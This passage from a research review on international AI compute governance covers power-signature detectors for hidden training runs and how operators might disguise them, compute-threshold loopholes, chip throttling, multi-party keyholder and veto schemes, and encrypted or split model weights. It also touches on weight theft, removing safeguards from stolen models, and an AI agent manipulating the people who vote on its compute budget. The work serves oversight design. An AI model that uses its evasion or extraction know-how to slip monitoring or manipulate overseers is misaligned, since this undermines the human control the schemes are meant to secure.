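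An owner who controls the chip's software could falsify such readings, so Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on tamper-resistant hardware, which a sensor clamped to the power cable doesn't need. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, recorded the current of a single chip running 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work, and told training, inference and other work apart with 97% accuracy. A detector built without examples of a given disguise still identified at least 99% of training for three of the four disguises tested.

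A meter on the whole building would be easier to install. During training, thousands of chips alternate between calculating and exchanging data about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular rhythm. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) tested a detector that follows this rhythm even when it drifts. Only one of eight ways to hide the rhythm worked. In its strongest form, it concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but the detector still caught at least 87% of runs over a full day. In small-scale experiments, hiding also required 93–267% more compute to train a model equally well. However, the power data was simulated, and other work with a similar rhythm could set off the detector.

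All these detectors look for signs of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead describes a system that records a chip's supply current during permitted work and flags anything different. On one H200 chip, the system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds. But if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors are making the initial recording, the system may later fail to flag hidden training.

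Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 100,000 separately monitored chips would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour, so software would have to combine the readings before anyone could act on them. Petrie and Aarne point out that a company facing a false alarm might also have to reveal confidential work to clear itself.

Classifiers are therefore more useful for checking declarations than for deciding on their own who needs a signature. Inspectors can use them to test a company's claim that a large cluster is only serving customers, but not to measure the size of a training run. Inspectors could also keep old recordings and re-examine them with better classifiers, so an operator who initially escaped detection might still be caught later.

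### How dangerous models could stay below the threshold

Even a perfect meter can enforce only the compute threshold in the agreement, and a fixed threshold would let through increasingly capable models as algorithms improve. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) gives estimates of algorithmic progress ranging from 3-fold to 60-fold a year, meaning that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by that factor annually. A model that needs 10²⁷ FLOP today would need only 10²⁵ in a little over four years at the slow end of that range, or in about 13 months at the fast end.

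Ansari lists four other loopholes, identified by Pistillo and Villalobos. A developer can fine-tune an existing model, which takes far less compute than training one from scratch. Distillation transfers abilities from a large model to a smaller one by training the small model on the large one's outputs. Model expansion adds weights to a model that was below the threshold when first trained. Inference scaling improves a model after training by giving it more computing time for each answer.

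FLOP counters could close some of these gaps if each model came with a record of its training compute. Petrie and Aarne's devices can attach a signed record to the weights they export, and a rule could add the recorded compute to the total for any later run that uses those weights. But this would also catch small users. If a university spent three days on one H100 adapting a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP to train, its run would count as more than 10²⁶ FLOP and need the keyholders' approval. Models already in circulation would have no such record.

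Scher and colleagues propose a separate ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP, which 100 H100s would reach in about a month. The university would be well below that limit. Miotti and colleagues would instead require a licence for changes that increase a model's capabilities. Their rule is closer to the real concern, but somebody would have to assess the model, since a meter can't measure capability.

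Inference is harder to control. As Barnett explains, a model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few. Someone who wanted to run a million copies would still need a large cluster, which a limit on cluster speed could cover but a limit on training could not.

### Lower caps and memory limits

Lowering the threshold as algorithms improve would mean having to find smaller clusters, which are harder to detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably spot a site with 10,000 H100s, which draws about 10 megawatts and needs conspicuous cooling equipment. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a 12-metre container. At 40% utilisation, those 100 chips could reach the 10²⁴ FLOP threshold for Scher and colleagues' ban in nine and a half months.

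These judgements assume that nobody is hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately concealed facilities with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Lower caps also bring more legitimate users under the rule. At the launch price, 100 H100s cost about $3.4 million, which many companies and universities can afford.

If developers learned to spread training across many small clusters, governments could limit the memory of unmonitored clusters, as Barnett suggests. During training, chips must store a model's weights and various working values, which together commonly take about 16 bytes per weight. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to train a model of about 80 billion weights without relying on slower storage. Setting the limit in gigabytes rather than chips would keep it from loosening as chips improved, since 16 of Nvidia's newer B200s have over 3,000 gigabytes.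 The limit would not prevent inference, though, because the leading open models take up only about 1,000 gigabytes.

Barnett also suggests that internet providers look for traffic that might indicate a distributed run, though a skilled operator might avoid detection. O'Gara and colleagues expect distributed training to cause less trouble for operating licences, since each chip needs a licence wherever it is.

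Barnett thinks that holding AI progress back for more than a few months would probably require governments to restrict some research too. Relatively few people can advance the frontier, so inspectors could track and interview them. This monitoring would be much less effective once AI systems could do the research themselves.

### Slowing a chip instead of stopping it

Shutting down a cluster because of a false alarm could be very costly. Throttling its chips, as Ma, Forzani and colleagues proposed in July 2026, would be a milder response. They simulated four controls on the memory system of an Nvidia A100. The controls reduce the size or speed of the chip's cache, a small store of frequently used data, or limit access to the memory its processing units share. Cutting one of these resources to an eighth of normal reduced performance by up to 80%, and the chip settled at its new speed in less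 than a tenth of a millisecond. The controls would add a negligible amount of circuitry to a modern accelerator.

The controls can also slow some kinds of computation more than others. Shrinking the cache greatly slowed prompt processing but barely affected answer generation, while slowing the cache had the opposite effect. Ma and colleagues tested only inference, so it is unknown how precisely the controls could target training.

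If a classifier flagged a job, the chips could slow down while the keyholders investigated. An innocent user whose job ran at a fifth of its normal speed for an hour would lose 48 minutes of work. This throttling would be less effective than RAND's 1% rule against a determined owner, who could make up for the 80% cut with five times as many chips, rather than the hundred times as many needed under RAND's rule.

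Ma and colleagues suggest that a trusted authority could trigger the slowdown with a signed command, and six of nine keyholders could sign it together. But the owner might block the command, so it would be safer to require a regularly renewed licence for full speed. The off-switches use the same kind of licence to control whether the hardware can run at all.

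## Who holds the keys, and what happens when one refuses

A flexHEG device enforces rules written in software, so anyone who can change that software can change what the chip inside is allowed to do. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes how several states, called approvers, might share this power. The manufacturer would put each approver's public key into every device during assembly. Aarne and Petrie consider the scheme simple and probably workable, but nobody has built it.

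### How the rules would change

1. The approvers negotiate a new version of the rules, and all of them sign it. Devices reject any version that lacks a signature.
2. Each version has its own expiry date, for example three months away, which the device tracks with an internal clock.
3. Before that date, the approvers sign a replacement and chip owners install it.
4. If the approvers can't agree on a replacement, a majority of them can extend the current version.
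5. If a version expires with neither a replacement nor an extension, the device locks, or falls back on a more restrictive set of rules already stored in it.

Without expiry dates, owners could ignore a stricter version of the rules and keep the old one. Aarne and Petrie also considered making updates voluntary, with owners proving which version they were running and facing retaliation if they fell behind. But an owner could install the new rules, prove it, and then go back to the old ones. Even if the devices prevented this, a state could delay updating until its rivals had updated, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules.

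The right lifetime for each version depends on how settled the software is. Aarne and Petrie suggest about a month for the first versions, which are likely to have bugs, and longer periods later, unless AI advances so fast that the rules need frequent revision. In *flexHEG*, a talk on the device, Dalrymple (2025) proposed letting governments update the rules perhaps every ten minutes so that they could respond to an AI emergency. Several governments could hardly negotiate in ten minutes, so they would have to agree on emergency rules in advance or let software sign for them. If every version also expired after ten minutes, any government whose signature was essential could stop the chips almost at once by not signing. A three-month lifetime gives diplomats time to settle a dispute, but it also lets owners delay a new restriction for up to three months.

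### What one refusal does

The effect of a refusal depends on what happens when nobody signs. Suppose the approvers are the United States, China, the European Union and a bloc of smaller states, and the current rules ban training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Three want to lower the limit to 10²⁵, but the fourth refuses. The three can extend the old limit or let everyone's chips lock, including their own. They will probably extend it, so a stricter limit takes effect only when the most risk-tolerant approver accepts it.

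Adding approvers makes unanimous agreement harder. If each has an independent 80% chance of supporting a restriction, three approvers will all support it 51% of the time, but nine will do so only 13% of the time. But a rule that rival powers have all signed is unlikely to serve the political aims of just one of them.

Without the majority extension, a holdout could not only block new restrictions but also demand concessions in return for its signature as the expiry date approached. Its own chips would lock too, so the threat would be most credible from a state with few chips to lose. An approver with 1% of the world's AI chips could stop the other 99%. Sastry and colleagues had this danger in mind when they warned that a shared switch could concentrate power among everyone with a veto.

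### Majorities that gang up on one state

Under k-of-n voting, a new version needs only k of n votes, say six of nine, so a single holdout can't block it. But six voters could write rules aimed at the other three. Aarne and Petrie give the example of a rule that slows down a type of chip or AI model used mainly by one state. The majority might do this because of a political quarrel, or to force the leading AI developer to share its technology.

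A state is safe from such a coalition only if it can block new rules by itself. Aarne and Petrie put the votes needed at n − k, or three under the 6-of-9 rule. The correct number is four, because a state that withheld three votes would leave six, which is enough to pass the rule. Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on having enough votes to block rules, which would bring back the veto for the most powerful members. A state might accept the risk of being outvoted if it could not predict which state would be targeted, since the same majority could restrain a rival that had become too powerful.

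The threshold can also vary with the decision. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing a number within a fixed range might need a simple majority, while replacing the whole system might need a supermajority. An update could also change the list of approvers. Dalrymple wanted this feature so that the scheme could begin with one or a few states and admit others later without new hardware.

The voting rule for changing membership needs particular care. If six of nine approvers could change the list, they could expel the other three. Requiring unanimity would prevent any expulsion, even of a state whose government has fallen to a coup, because the new rulers would have to approve their own removal.

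Petrie and Aarne's sample code checks each approver's signature separately, which would leave a record of who approved a change. Proving that a state did not sign something is harder and would probably require hardware evidence from every device that held the state's private key.

### An approver that has already escaped

Suppose one approver secretly finds a flaw that frees all its own chips from the rules. If extensions also required unanimity, that approver could refuse to sign one and let the current version expire. Everyone else's chips would lock while its own kept running.

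A majority extension keeps the other states' chips running, but those states would still have to obey rules that the escaped state ignored. They could not relax the rules to catch up, or repair the flaw, without the escaped state's signature. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of such a one-sided failure could lead important states to reject shared rules. They see less danger in an agreement that only verifies compliance, because its members can stop complying as soon as they detect cheating.

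If one state escapes the controls, k-of-n voting has an advantage over unanimity. With a threshold of six votes out of nine, the other states could outvote it and either fix the flaw or lift the restrictions on their own chips. The states most afraid of a hostile coalition might have to accept the risk of being outvoted by one, so that a cheating state can't veto the response.

### Signing two versions in secret

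If any single approver could extend the current rules, nobody could threaten a shutdown, but an approver could evade stricter rules. It could join the others in signing them, secretly extend the old version as well, and use that version in some of its own data centres. The devices there could not detect that a newer version existed.

Aarne and Petrie discuss three remedies:

- Requiring a majority for extensions means that a cheat needs accomplices. With only three approvers, however, any two could refuse an extension and make demands of the third.
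- Chips could attest to the version they are running, and refuse to return to an older one. A state could still claim that some chips had been lost in transit and run them at a secret site.
- Each approver could keep its private key inside a flexHEG device that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign two versions with overlapping lifetimes. The details need more research, and the method fails if the approver has another copy of the key.

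Operating licences might help with the missing chips. If each chip needed its own regularly renewed licence, a government could show good faith by proving that it had issued none to the chips it had reported lost. However, as with rule changes, it is hard to prove that something was never signed.

### Rules that no vote can remove

The fallback rules in step 5, called the baseline ruleset, limit the harm a refusal can do. Aarne and Petrie compare them to a bill of rights. For example, a device might always allow any computation in a small cluster with a slow connection to the outside. Petrie and colleagues add that authorities could permanently approve particular workloads, such as common scientific simulations or a popular AI model running with specified safeguards. Most chips that serve existing models might then never need a licence.

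If the baseline covered most everyday uses, a failed negotiation would be much less disruptive, and the approvers might not need extensions. States might also be more willing to give up their vetoes, since a state that lost a vote could fall back on the baseline. Aarne and Petrie doubt that the fallback would satisfy major powers, because it would shut them out of frontier research for as long as they refused the new rules.

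The permanence that protects owners also makes mistakes hard to correct. If researchers find a security flaw in the baseline, nobody can force owners to fix it. A permanently approved model may turn out to be dangerous years later. If states could approve workloads on their own, they could exempt their own projects from the shared rules. Petrie and Aarne also find the right level hard to choose, since a generous baseline leaves little for the approvers to govern, while a very strict one gives owners almost no protection.

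A ratchet is a requirement that each new version of the rules be more permissive than the last. It's easy to build because the devices never force an update, so owners install only those that give them more freedom. Aarne and Petrie imagine using a ratchet after a serious AI accident. The first version would ban all workloads above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which ones were safe. Every relaxation would need all the signatures, so the most cautious approver would set the pace instead of the most risk-tolerant one. The drawback is that the approvers could not tighten the rules in response to a new danger or force owners to fix a flaw.

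More ambitiously, Dalrymple wanted updates to be able to rule out certain policies permanently, so that governments could make credible promises about how they would use the system. A device can easily check whether a compute limit has gone up or down, but code that recognises an unfair policy is much harder to write. For example, a restriction on chips with a certain amount of memory might look neutral but affect only one country's manufacturer.

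Petrie and colleagues also describe binding commitments, which need no common rule-maker. Each state would lock its own devices into agreed rules for a fixed period and prove to the others that it could not undo this. If the period were six months and every state promised to renew two months early, a missed renewal would give the others two months' warning. States could take turns committing small batches of devices, so that none had to commit all of its devices first. Nobody could veto another state's rules, but a state that chose not to renew would be free of the agreed rules once its period ended.

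### The case for keeping the veto

Aarne and Petrie also present an argument in favor of the veto. Advanced AI could affect everyone and perhaps threaten humanity's survival, so development should arguably continue only while all the major stakeholders consent, and the chips should stop if talks fail.

They think this would be most feasible if the devices treated AI research differently from the use of existing models. Without unanimous approval, research chips would stop, while chips running existing models would fall back on a baseline that let them continue but banned research. A holdout could then halt new training without cutting off services that people relied on, which would reduce the opportunity for blackmail that worried Critch and Krueger in 2020.

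The argument is persuasive only when a refusal stops something dangerous. If the old rules already permit a risky kind of training and a majority keeps extending them, the veto protects whoever wants to continue that training. Separating research from use may also be hard, because an AI system that designs experiments or writes training code is doing research while it runs as a finished model.

### One signature or all of them

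The same choice arises with operating licences. Petrie and colleagues describe one arrangement that requires a licence from any one of several governments, and another that requires all or most of them to sign. With nine governments, the options are as follows.

| Signatures a chip needs | Governments needed to keep it running | Refusals needed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 9 | 1 | 9 |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 5 |
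| 6 of 9 | 6 | 4 |
| 9 of 9 | 9 | 1 |

If m of n governments must sign, it takes n − m + 1 refusals to stop a chip. Any one government can therefore switch off everyone's chips if all must sign, but all of them must refuse if one signature is enough.

The any-signature rule therefore answers much of the objection Ansari reports, that states will not accept a remote off-switch that a rival controls. A small country in a dispute with the United States could get its licences from China or the European Union. Petrie and colleagues would protect location checks similarly, by letting devices trust servers run by several states.

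But this rule does almost nothing to prevent unilateral use, because a government that holds a key can license its own secret project. It also makes theft easier. If an attacker has an independent 10% chance of compromising each of the nine keys, the chance of getting at least one is 61%.

A scheme could combine the two rules. One signature would be enough for ordinary operation, so no state would need to fear a rival shutting down its hospitals or banks. To join a frontier-scale cluster, a device would need a second certificate signed by six of the nine key holders. A government could then refuse to support a dangerous training run without threatening another country's economy. The devices would have to measure cluster size reliably, which a simple licence lock can't do.

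### Who could be trusted with a key

A good keyholder is independent of whoever wants to run the job, can withstand threats and bribes, understands the request, and has some accepted right to decide. No candidate clearly meets all four conditions. The ratings below are rough judgements, since none of these groups has yet served as a keyholder.

| Candidate | Independence | Exposure to pressure | Competence | Legitimacy |
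|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major states | High between rivals | Low | High | Strong at home, disputed abroad |
| Blocs of smaller states | Depends on their alliances | High for each member, lower for the bloc | Uneven | Broad |
| Branches of one government | Good while the constitution holds | High during a coup | Depends on expert staff | Strong at home, weak abroad |
| AI and chip companies | Low | High from their home government | Very high | Weak |
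| Regulators and auditors | Depends on who appoints and pays them | High from their home government | High if they have access | Rests on law |
| Civil bodies | Potentially high | High without legal protection | Uneven | Depends on how members are chosen |

Major states can best resist pressure, but they are also the parties most able to misuse a large cluster. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty run by a council that starts with only the United States and China. States with significant power or leverage over AI development could join later. Scher and colleagues want few decision-makers so that the agreement can adapt faster. While the council has only two members, each could restrain the other, but no third country could restrain a bargain between them.

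Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could act together as one approver, which would also give them a reason to join. The bloc would need its own voting rule for using its key. A great power could then pressure members one by one until it had enough votes to obtain or prevent the bloc's signature.

Dividing keys among a country's executive, legislature and courts would restrain a leader who still obeyed the constitution. It would be much weaker against a coup, because the same police force could arrest all three keyholders.

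Companies understand training runs best, and Aarne and Petrie think some multinationals might have enough leverage to negotiate a vote. However, a company's vote shouldn't count towards approving its own job, and its competitors would have a commercial reason to refuse approval.

Sastry and colleagues say that regulators, auditors and other keyholders need incentives to judge risks accurately. Such incentives are hard to design because a regulator will be blamed for approving a disastrous run, while few people will notice the benefits lost when a safe run is refused. This biases regulators towards refusal, whereas an auditor paid by the developer is biased towards approval. Sastry and colleagues recommend judicial review, internal inspectors and public reporting for compute controls in general, and these could expose both biases.

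A varied group of keyholders would be less likely to share the same weakness. The devices could require six signatures from at least three countries, including one from outside government. Petrie and Aarne's update process could accommodate these conditions.

### Grounds for refusal and a right of appeal

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) proposes procedures that might make a veto harder to abuse. Under the proposal, universities, funders and other institutions could block transfers or uses of AI research when there is a credible risk of military use or other serious abuse. A group would decide whether to veto, only on grounds defined in advance, and the losing side could appeal. The law or institutional rules would protect those who refused from retaliation.

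Sahoo and colleagues cite as one precedent the ethics boards that review medical research in the United States. Each board includes scientists, ethicists and community representatives, and a study can't start without its approval. Sahoo and colleagues credit the boards with reducing abuse, but acknowledge that their quality varies and that institutions can capture them. They draw another warning from nuclear inspections. The International Atomic Energy Agency can refer violations to the UN Security Council, where a permanent member can veto action against itself or an ally. This is a good reason not to let a state vote on complaints about its own AI chips.

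The paper's numerical model is much weaker evidence than these precedents. With its standard settings and a chain of six decision-makers, only 13% of responsibility for preventing harm is enforceable without a veto. With a veto, the figure is 100%, but only because Sahoo and colleagues assume it is. The model also leaves out veto-holders who disagree, make mistakes or demand favours.

Hardware makes appeals more difficult. A chip can check whether a signature is present, but not why one is missing, so it would treat a principled refusal and attempted blackmail the same. If an appeal panel overruled a keyholder who still refused to sign, the chip would have to accept the panel's signature instead. The panel would then hold a key, and would need the same independence and protection as the other keyholders.

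Sahoo and colleagues also want to give binding votes to the communities most exposed to harm, such as people under heavy surveillance. These communities may recognise dangers that officials overlook, but somebody must decide which ones qualify and who speaks for them.

*Resourced Authority* takes public participation further by letting the people affected by an AI agent vote on its computing budget. Each verified person can pledge credits for or against the agent. Software adds up the square roots of the pledges on each side and squares each total. Five supporters who pledge 4 credits each, 20 in all, get (2 + 2 + 2 + 2 + 2)² = 100 points and outvote a single opponent who pledges 36 credits and gets 36 points.

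If the agent wins by a large enough margin, it receives a signed compute licence for a limited period, up to a safety limit that voters can't raise. It needs less support to continue than to start. Losing the vote leads to a pause and a review rather than an instant shutdown, partly because an instant kill switch would invite manipulation.

The scheme is meant for agents whose mistakes people can reverse, such as one that allocates a city's resources. *Resourced Authority* explicitly excludes catastrophic harm, so the scheme would not suit decisions about the most dangerous training runs. The scheme's main unsolved problem is that the agent might manipulate the people voting on it. Someone also has to hold the key that turns the result of the vote into a signature. This could be a regulator, an escrow agent or a group of the voters' representatives, and whoever holds the key could ignore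 the vote.

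## Model weights that need several parties to decrypt

Keyholders can also control a finished model directly, by holding the key that decrypts its weights. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) describes one version, called model locking. The chips that train a model encrypt its weights before exporting them. Researchers can train and test the model, but they can't publish it or move it to other machines until an outside body releases the key. That body could be a regulator, a treaty organisation or a group of safety evaluators. The paper mentions only briefly that several parties might have to authorise a release together.

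The lock has to start during training, because a developer that trains on ordinary chips has an unencrypted copy from the start and can't prove later that it deleted every copy. Al Ramiah and colleagues also acknowledge that model locking doesn't stop the developer from misusing the model on its own cluster. To restrain the head of an AI company, the keyholders would have to control each use of the model as well as its release.

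### A 32-byte key or a terabyte of shares

The simplest design keeps the weights in one encrypted file and splits only the key. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long, and under Shamir's secret sharing each keyholder's share is about as long as the key, so nine shares total roughly 300 bytes. The encrypted file can be stored on any server, since nobody can read it without the key.

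The keyholders could apply secret sharing to the weights themselves instead of the key. A share must not rule out any possible value of the secret, so it can't be shorter than the secret. Each one-byte weight becomes nine one-byte shares, and each keyholder has to store a terabyte, about 30 billion times as much as a share of the key. The group no longer depends on the strength of a cipher, but it gains little from this because whoever runs the model still has to collect enough shares to reconstruct the weights.

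### A slice of the model for each party

Splitting the model into pieces takes less storage. A neural network is a series of layers, each passing its results to the next, so nine parties could each hold a ninth of the model, or about 111 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the data pass through every party's machines in turn. Any party can stop the model by switching off its machines, so the model runs only while all nine consent. A proposed international project would split a model among nine states, and some networks split one among volunteers.

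Unlike a Shamir share, a slice of the model reveals part of the secret. Someone with eight of the nine slices could try to train a replacement for the last one. *Scaling shared model governance via model splitting* (Martic et al., 2018) treats the difficulty of training that replacement as the upper limit on the method's security. In the paper's experiments, the difficulty depended more on which layers were missing than on how many weights those layers contained.

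*Secure Multiparty Generative AI* (2024) makes a stronger claim for a similar design, in which the model's owner doesn't tell the servers which layers they are running. It argues that as long as one server stays honest, the others can't reconstruct the whole model. That may be true of an exact copy, but most thieves would be satisfied with a repaired model that works almost as well.

### Computing without assembling the weights

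Secure multi-party computation lets several parties run a model while each holds only shares of its weights. Suppose the model must multiply a weight of 7 by a value of 5. Party A's shares of the weight and the value are 3 and 1, and party B's are 4 and 4. The product is (3 + 4) × (1 + 4), or 3 + 12 + 4 + 16 = 35. A can calculate the 3 alone and B can calculate the 16 alone, but the 12 and the 4 each multiply a number from A by a number from B. The parties work out shares of those two terms by exchanging numbers masked with random values prepared in advance.

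When the parties hold only shares of the weights, the model's multiplications are easier to compute than its comparisons and nonlinear functions, which take many rounds of messages. But no usable copy of the weights ever exists in one place, and parties can withdraw their consent at any time by going offline.

The method is far too slow for large models. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) cites a time of about five minutes per token for a model with 7 billion weights. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems. In one of them, PUMA, three parties run a model of that size and take 164 seconds for each token after the first. At that rate, a 500-token answer takes about 23 hours. The table gives the review's figures for one token.

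| System | 7–13 billion weights (published) | 70 billion (projected) | 405 billion (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a helper, excluding preparation | 23–38 seconds | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 seconds | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 seconds | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

SIGMA looks fast partly because its figures leave out the random data that the helper must prepare, which comes to 255–419 gigabytes per token even at the published sizes. If PUMA's running time kept growing in proportion to the model, a model with a trillion weights would take more than six hours per token, and a 500-token answer would take over four months. Many very large models use only some of their weights for each token, which would reduce the time. But the largest ordinary model that any system in the review had run under full cryptographic protection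 had 13 billion weights, a record set in 2024.

Newer work has brought modest gains. *FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) runs models 1.24 to 1.5 times as fast as SIGMA. *Cachemir* (Yu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting them, and needs less than 100 seconds per token for a model with 8 billion weights. *PermLLM* (2024) takes about three seconds per token because it shuffles some values instead of encrypting them, but Das and colleagues report that attackers have since recovered weights from systems protected by shuffling.

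Much of this research also solves the different problem of hiding a customer's prompt from the company that runs the model. In *Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference*, Gupta, Katz and Miers (2026) handled a model with 70 billion weights, but anyone can download that model. *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference* (2026) leaves the weights unencrypted on the server. Das and colleagues found that 49 of the 62 systems protect both the prompt and the weights. Usually, though, these systems hide the weights from the customer, while the developer keeps the whole model.

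Rival governments would need still stronger protection. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume that every party follows the procedure and only tries to learn what it can from the messages it receives. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) estimates that, with security against a party that cheats, one query to a model with 7 billion weights would take 11 minutes on a local network and 2.4 hours over long distances. Adding trusted hardware modules would cut the long-distance time to about six and a half minutes, but the parties would then have to trust hardware again, which computing on shares was supposed to avoid.

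### Decrypting inside protected hardware

*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* cites benchmarks in which running a model in a trusted execution environment adds less than 7% overhead. Practical schemes therefore let the hardware decrypt the weights and try to stop anyone from extracting them. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed such hardware as one route to shared control of a model but described the approach as hypothetical. A year later, Al Ramiah and colleagues cited an estimate that model locking was one to five years away.

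With a 6-of-9 rule, the procedure might look like this:

1. The training chips generate a key, encrypt the weights with it and send each of the nine keyholders one share. No person ever sees the whole key.
2. The developer asks to run the model on a particular cluster, and the cluster sends the keyholders an attestation report.
3. Each keyholder who agrees checks the report for genuine hardware and approved software, then encrypts their share so that only this cluster can read it.
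4. Once it has six shares, the cluster rebuilds the key and decrypts the weights in protected memory.
5. When the approved period ends or the power fails, the cluster erases the key and the decrypted weights.

FlexHEG devices could do much of this. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the devices could encrypt weights so that only specific other devices can decrypt them, and then run the model only with agreed safeguards in place.

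Engineers could also tie the weights more tightly to the hardware. *Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes chips whose unique physical variations are needed to run the model correctly, and others with the weights built permanently into their transistors. A thief couldn't copy built-in weights as a file, but anyone who had the chip could run the model for as long as the chip lasted, so sharing control would still require an operating licence.

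### What one approval leaves behind

If the keyholders give the key to the developer instead of to sealed hardware, the developer can save the decrypted weights. Copying a terabyte at 10 gigabits a second takes about 13 minutes. Unlike an operating licence, the developer's copy doesn't expire, and it still works if the keyholders destroy their shares or encrypt the model again with a new key.

Repeated approval helps if the weights never leave the hardware. If the cluster has to erase its key every week and ask for six new shares, a refusal takes effect within a week. But frequent renewal also makes accidental blockages more likely. Under a 6-of-9 rule that blocks 0.8% of requests, as in the earlier example, weekly renewals have about a 35% chance of failing at least once in a year. Asking well before the deadline would leave time to try again.

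Some parties may want access that nobody can withdraw. Petrie and colleagues suggest that a leading AI state could reassure a rival by placing its model on flexHEG devices that the rival controls. The rival could use the model privately and irrevocably, but couldn't copy or modify it. This might reduce the incentive to attack the leader, but the other keyholders would have no way to stop the rival from using the model.

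Repeated approval gives no protection after someone has extracted the weights, and a thief needs to do that only once. The terabyte model in the example would fill the memory of 13 H100s. If each chip held the key to the whole file, a thief would need to break into only one. Encrypting each chip's portion with a separate key would force the thief to break into all 13, which a well-equipped state could probably do.

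### Two custodians and a slow exit

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes defences against a state operation with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It aims to make adequate protection possible by 2028 or 2029. It requires two authorised people to approve sensitive operations on the weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. The laboratory could enforce this by giving each person only part of a secret.

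The weights stay in an isolated part of the network, called a weight enclave, inside a single building. The enclave runs only code that staff have tested and signed. Hardware limits how fast data can leave, so that stealing the weights takes too long even if the other defences fail.

The standard lets each laboratory set its own exact limit on outgoing bandwidth. At 100 kilobits a second, sending out a terabyte of weights would take about two and a half years, but the model could still send out around 3,000 tokens of text a second at four bytes each. That might be enough for a laboratory that uses the model mainly to automate its own research, which is a primary use case for the standard. It would be far too little for a popular chatbot. Sending a million people 50 tokens a second each would take 200 megabytes a second, and at that rate a thief could remove the weights in less than an hour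 and a half.

The laboratory's chief executive can replace both custodians, so sharing control would mean giving part of the secret to a regulator or another government. That outsider would also need to inspect the data limiter and the approved code, because the laboratory controls both. Outsiders couldn't impose this arrangement alone. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) found in *From Models to Services* that customers can't adopt any of the cryptographic or hardware protections against an AI provider without that provider's cooperation, so outside keyholders would probably need a law or treaty that requires the laboratory to cooperate.

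Current chips also fall short of the standard. Thiergart and colleagues point out that memory isolation in Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on the server's CPU. Attackers might also extract data by combining several authorised operations, none of which would reveal it alone.

### A sealed module for the weights

Gekker and colleagues describe a secure weight module, which would have fewer parts to attack. It would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside one tamper-resistant enclosure. It would have no operating system and would accept only a few commands, mainly requests for answers. Fixed circuits would keep the weights separate from the data going in and out, and an independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. Gekker and colleagues think the complete module is probably several years from production, and suggest it should slow the model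 by less than 10%.

If the module also required six of nine keyholders to renew its permission, nobody, including the owner, could use the weights without that renewal. The designers could also leave out any command for further training, so the owner couldn't remove the model's safeguards. Gekker and colleagues don't settle who would generate, hold and replace the keys, but they note that the manufacturer usually does this for today's trusted execution environments. A manufacturer that kept a master key to the module could bypass all nine keyholders.

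Even a perfect module has to output the model's answers, so someone who collects enough of them could train an imitation of the model on them. The keyholders would have no control over the imitation, because its weights would be new and unencrypted. The module could reveal less about each answer, add small random errors or detect suspicious patterns of questions, but Gekker and colleagues consider the problem unsolved for many uses.

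### Weights that are already out

Keyholders cannot stop people from running a model whose weights have been published, or stop a thief who has an unencrypted copy. Gekker and colleagues warn that an attacker with the weights can remove a model's safeguards with relatively few training examples while keeping its full capabilities. The 13 H100s needed to hold the trillion-weight model would have cost about $440,000 at launch. Scher and colleagues would monitor clusters of more than 16 chips, so a cluster of 13 would fall below their threshold. Running a thousand copies would take about 13,000 chips, enough for limits on cluster size to apply.

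A stolen copy of the encrypted file is less dangerous than unencrypted weights, but it remains a risk indefinitely. Refreshing the keyholders' shares doesn't change the key, so a thief who kept the file could still decrypt it years later by obtaining six old shares from the same period. Encrypting the model again with a new key would protect only new copies.

Locking a new model is most valuable while it is well ahead of the models anyone can download. If an open model matches it a year later, the keyholders' refusal to decrypt it will have delayed access to those capabilities by a year.

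## Jointly owned facilities that exist: Urenco, Eurodif and the LUMI supercomputer

Joint ownership of AI compute needs no new technology, whereas locks on chips and model weights mostly depend on hardware that nobody has built. States have jointly owned uranium enrichment plants for more than fifty years and, more recently, supercomputers. A partner in such a venture may own a share, have a vote, or host the facility, but may have one of these powers without the others.

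| Facility | Owners | Who decides | Who holds the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urenco | Britain, the Netherlands and two German companies, a third per country | Three governments, unanimously, on matters listed in a treaty; the board on business | Britain, the Netherlands, Germany and the United States, one plant each |
| Eurodif in the 1970s | France 43%, Italy 25%, Belgium and Spain 11% each, Iran 10% | The company, under French law | France |
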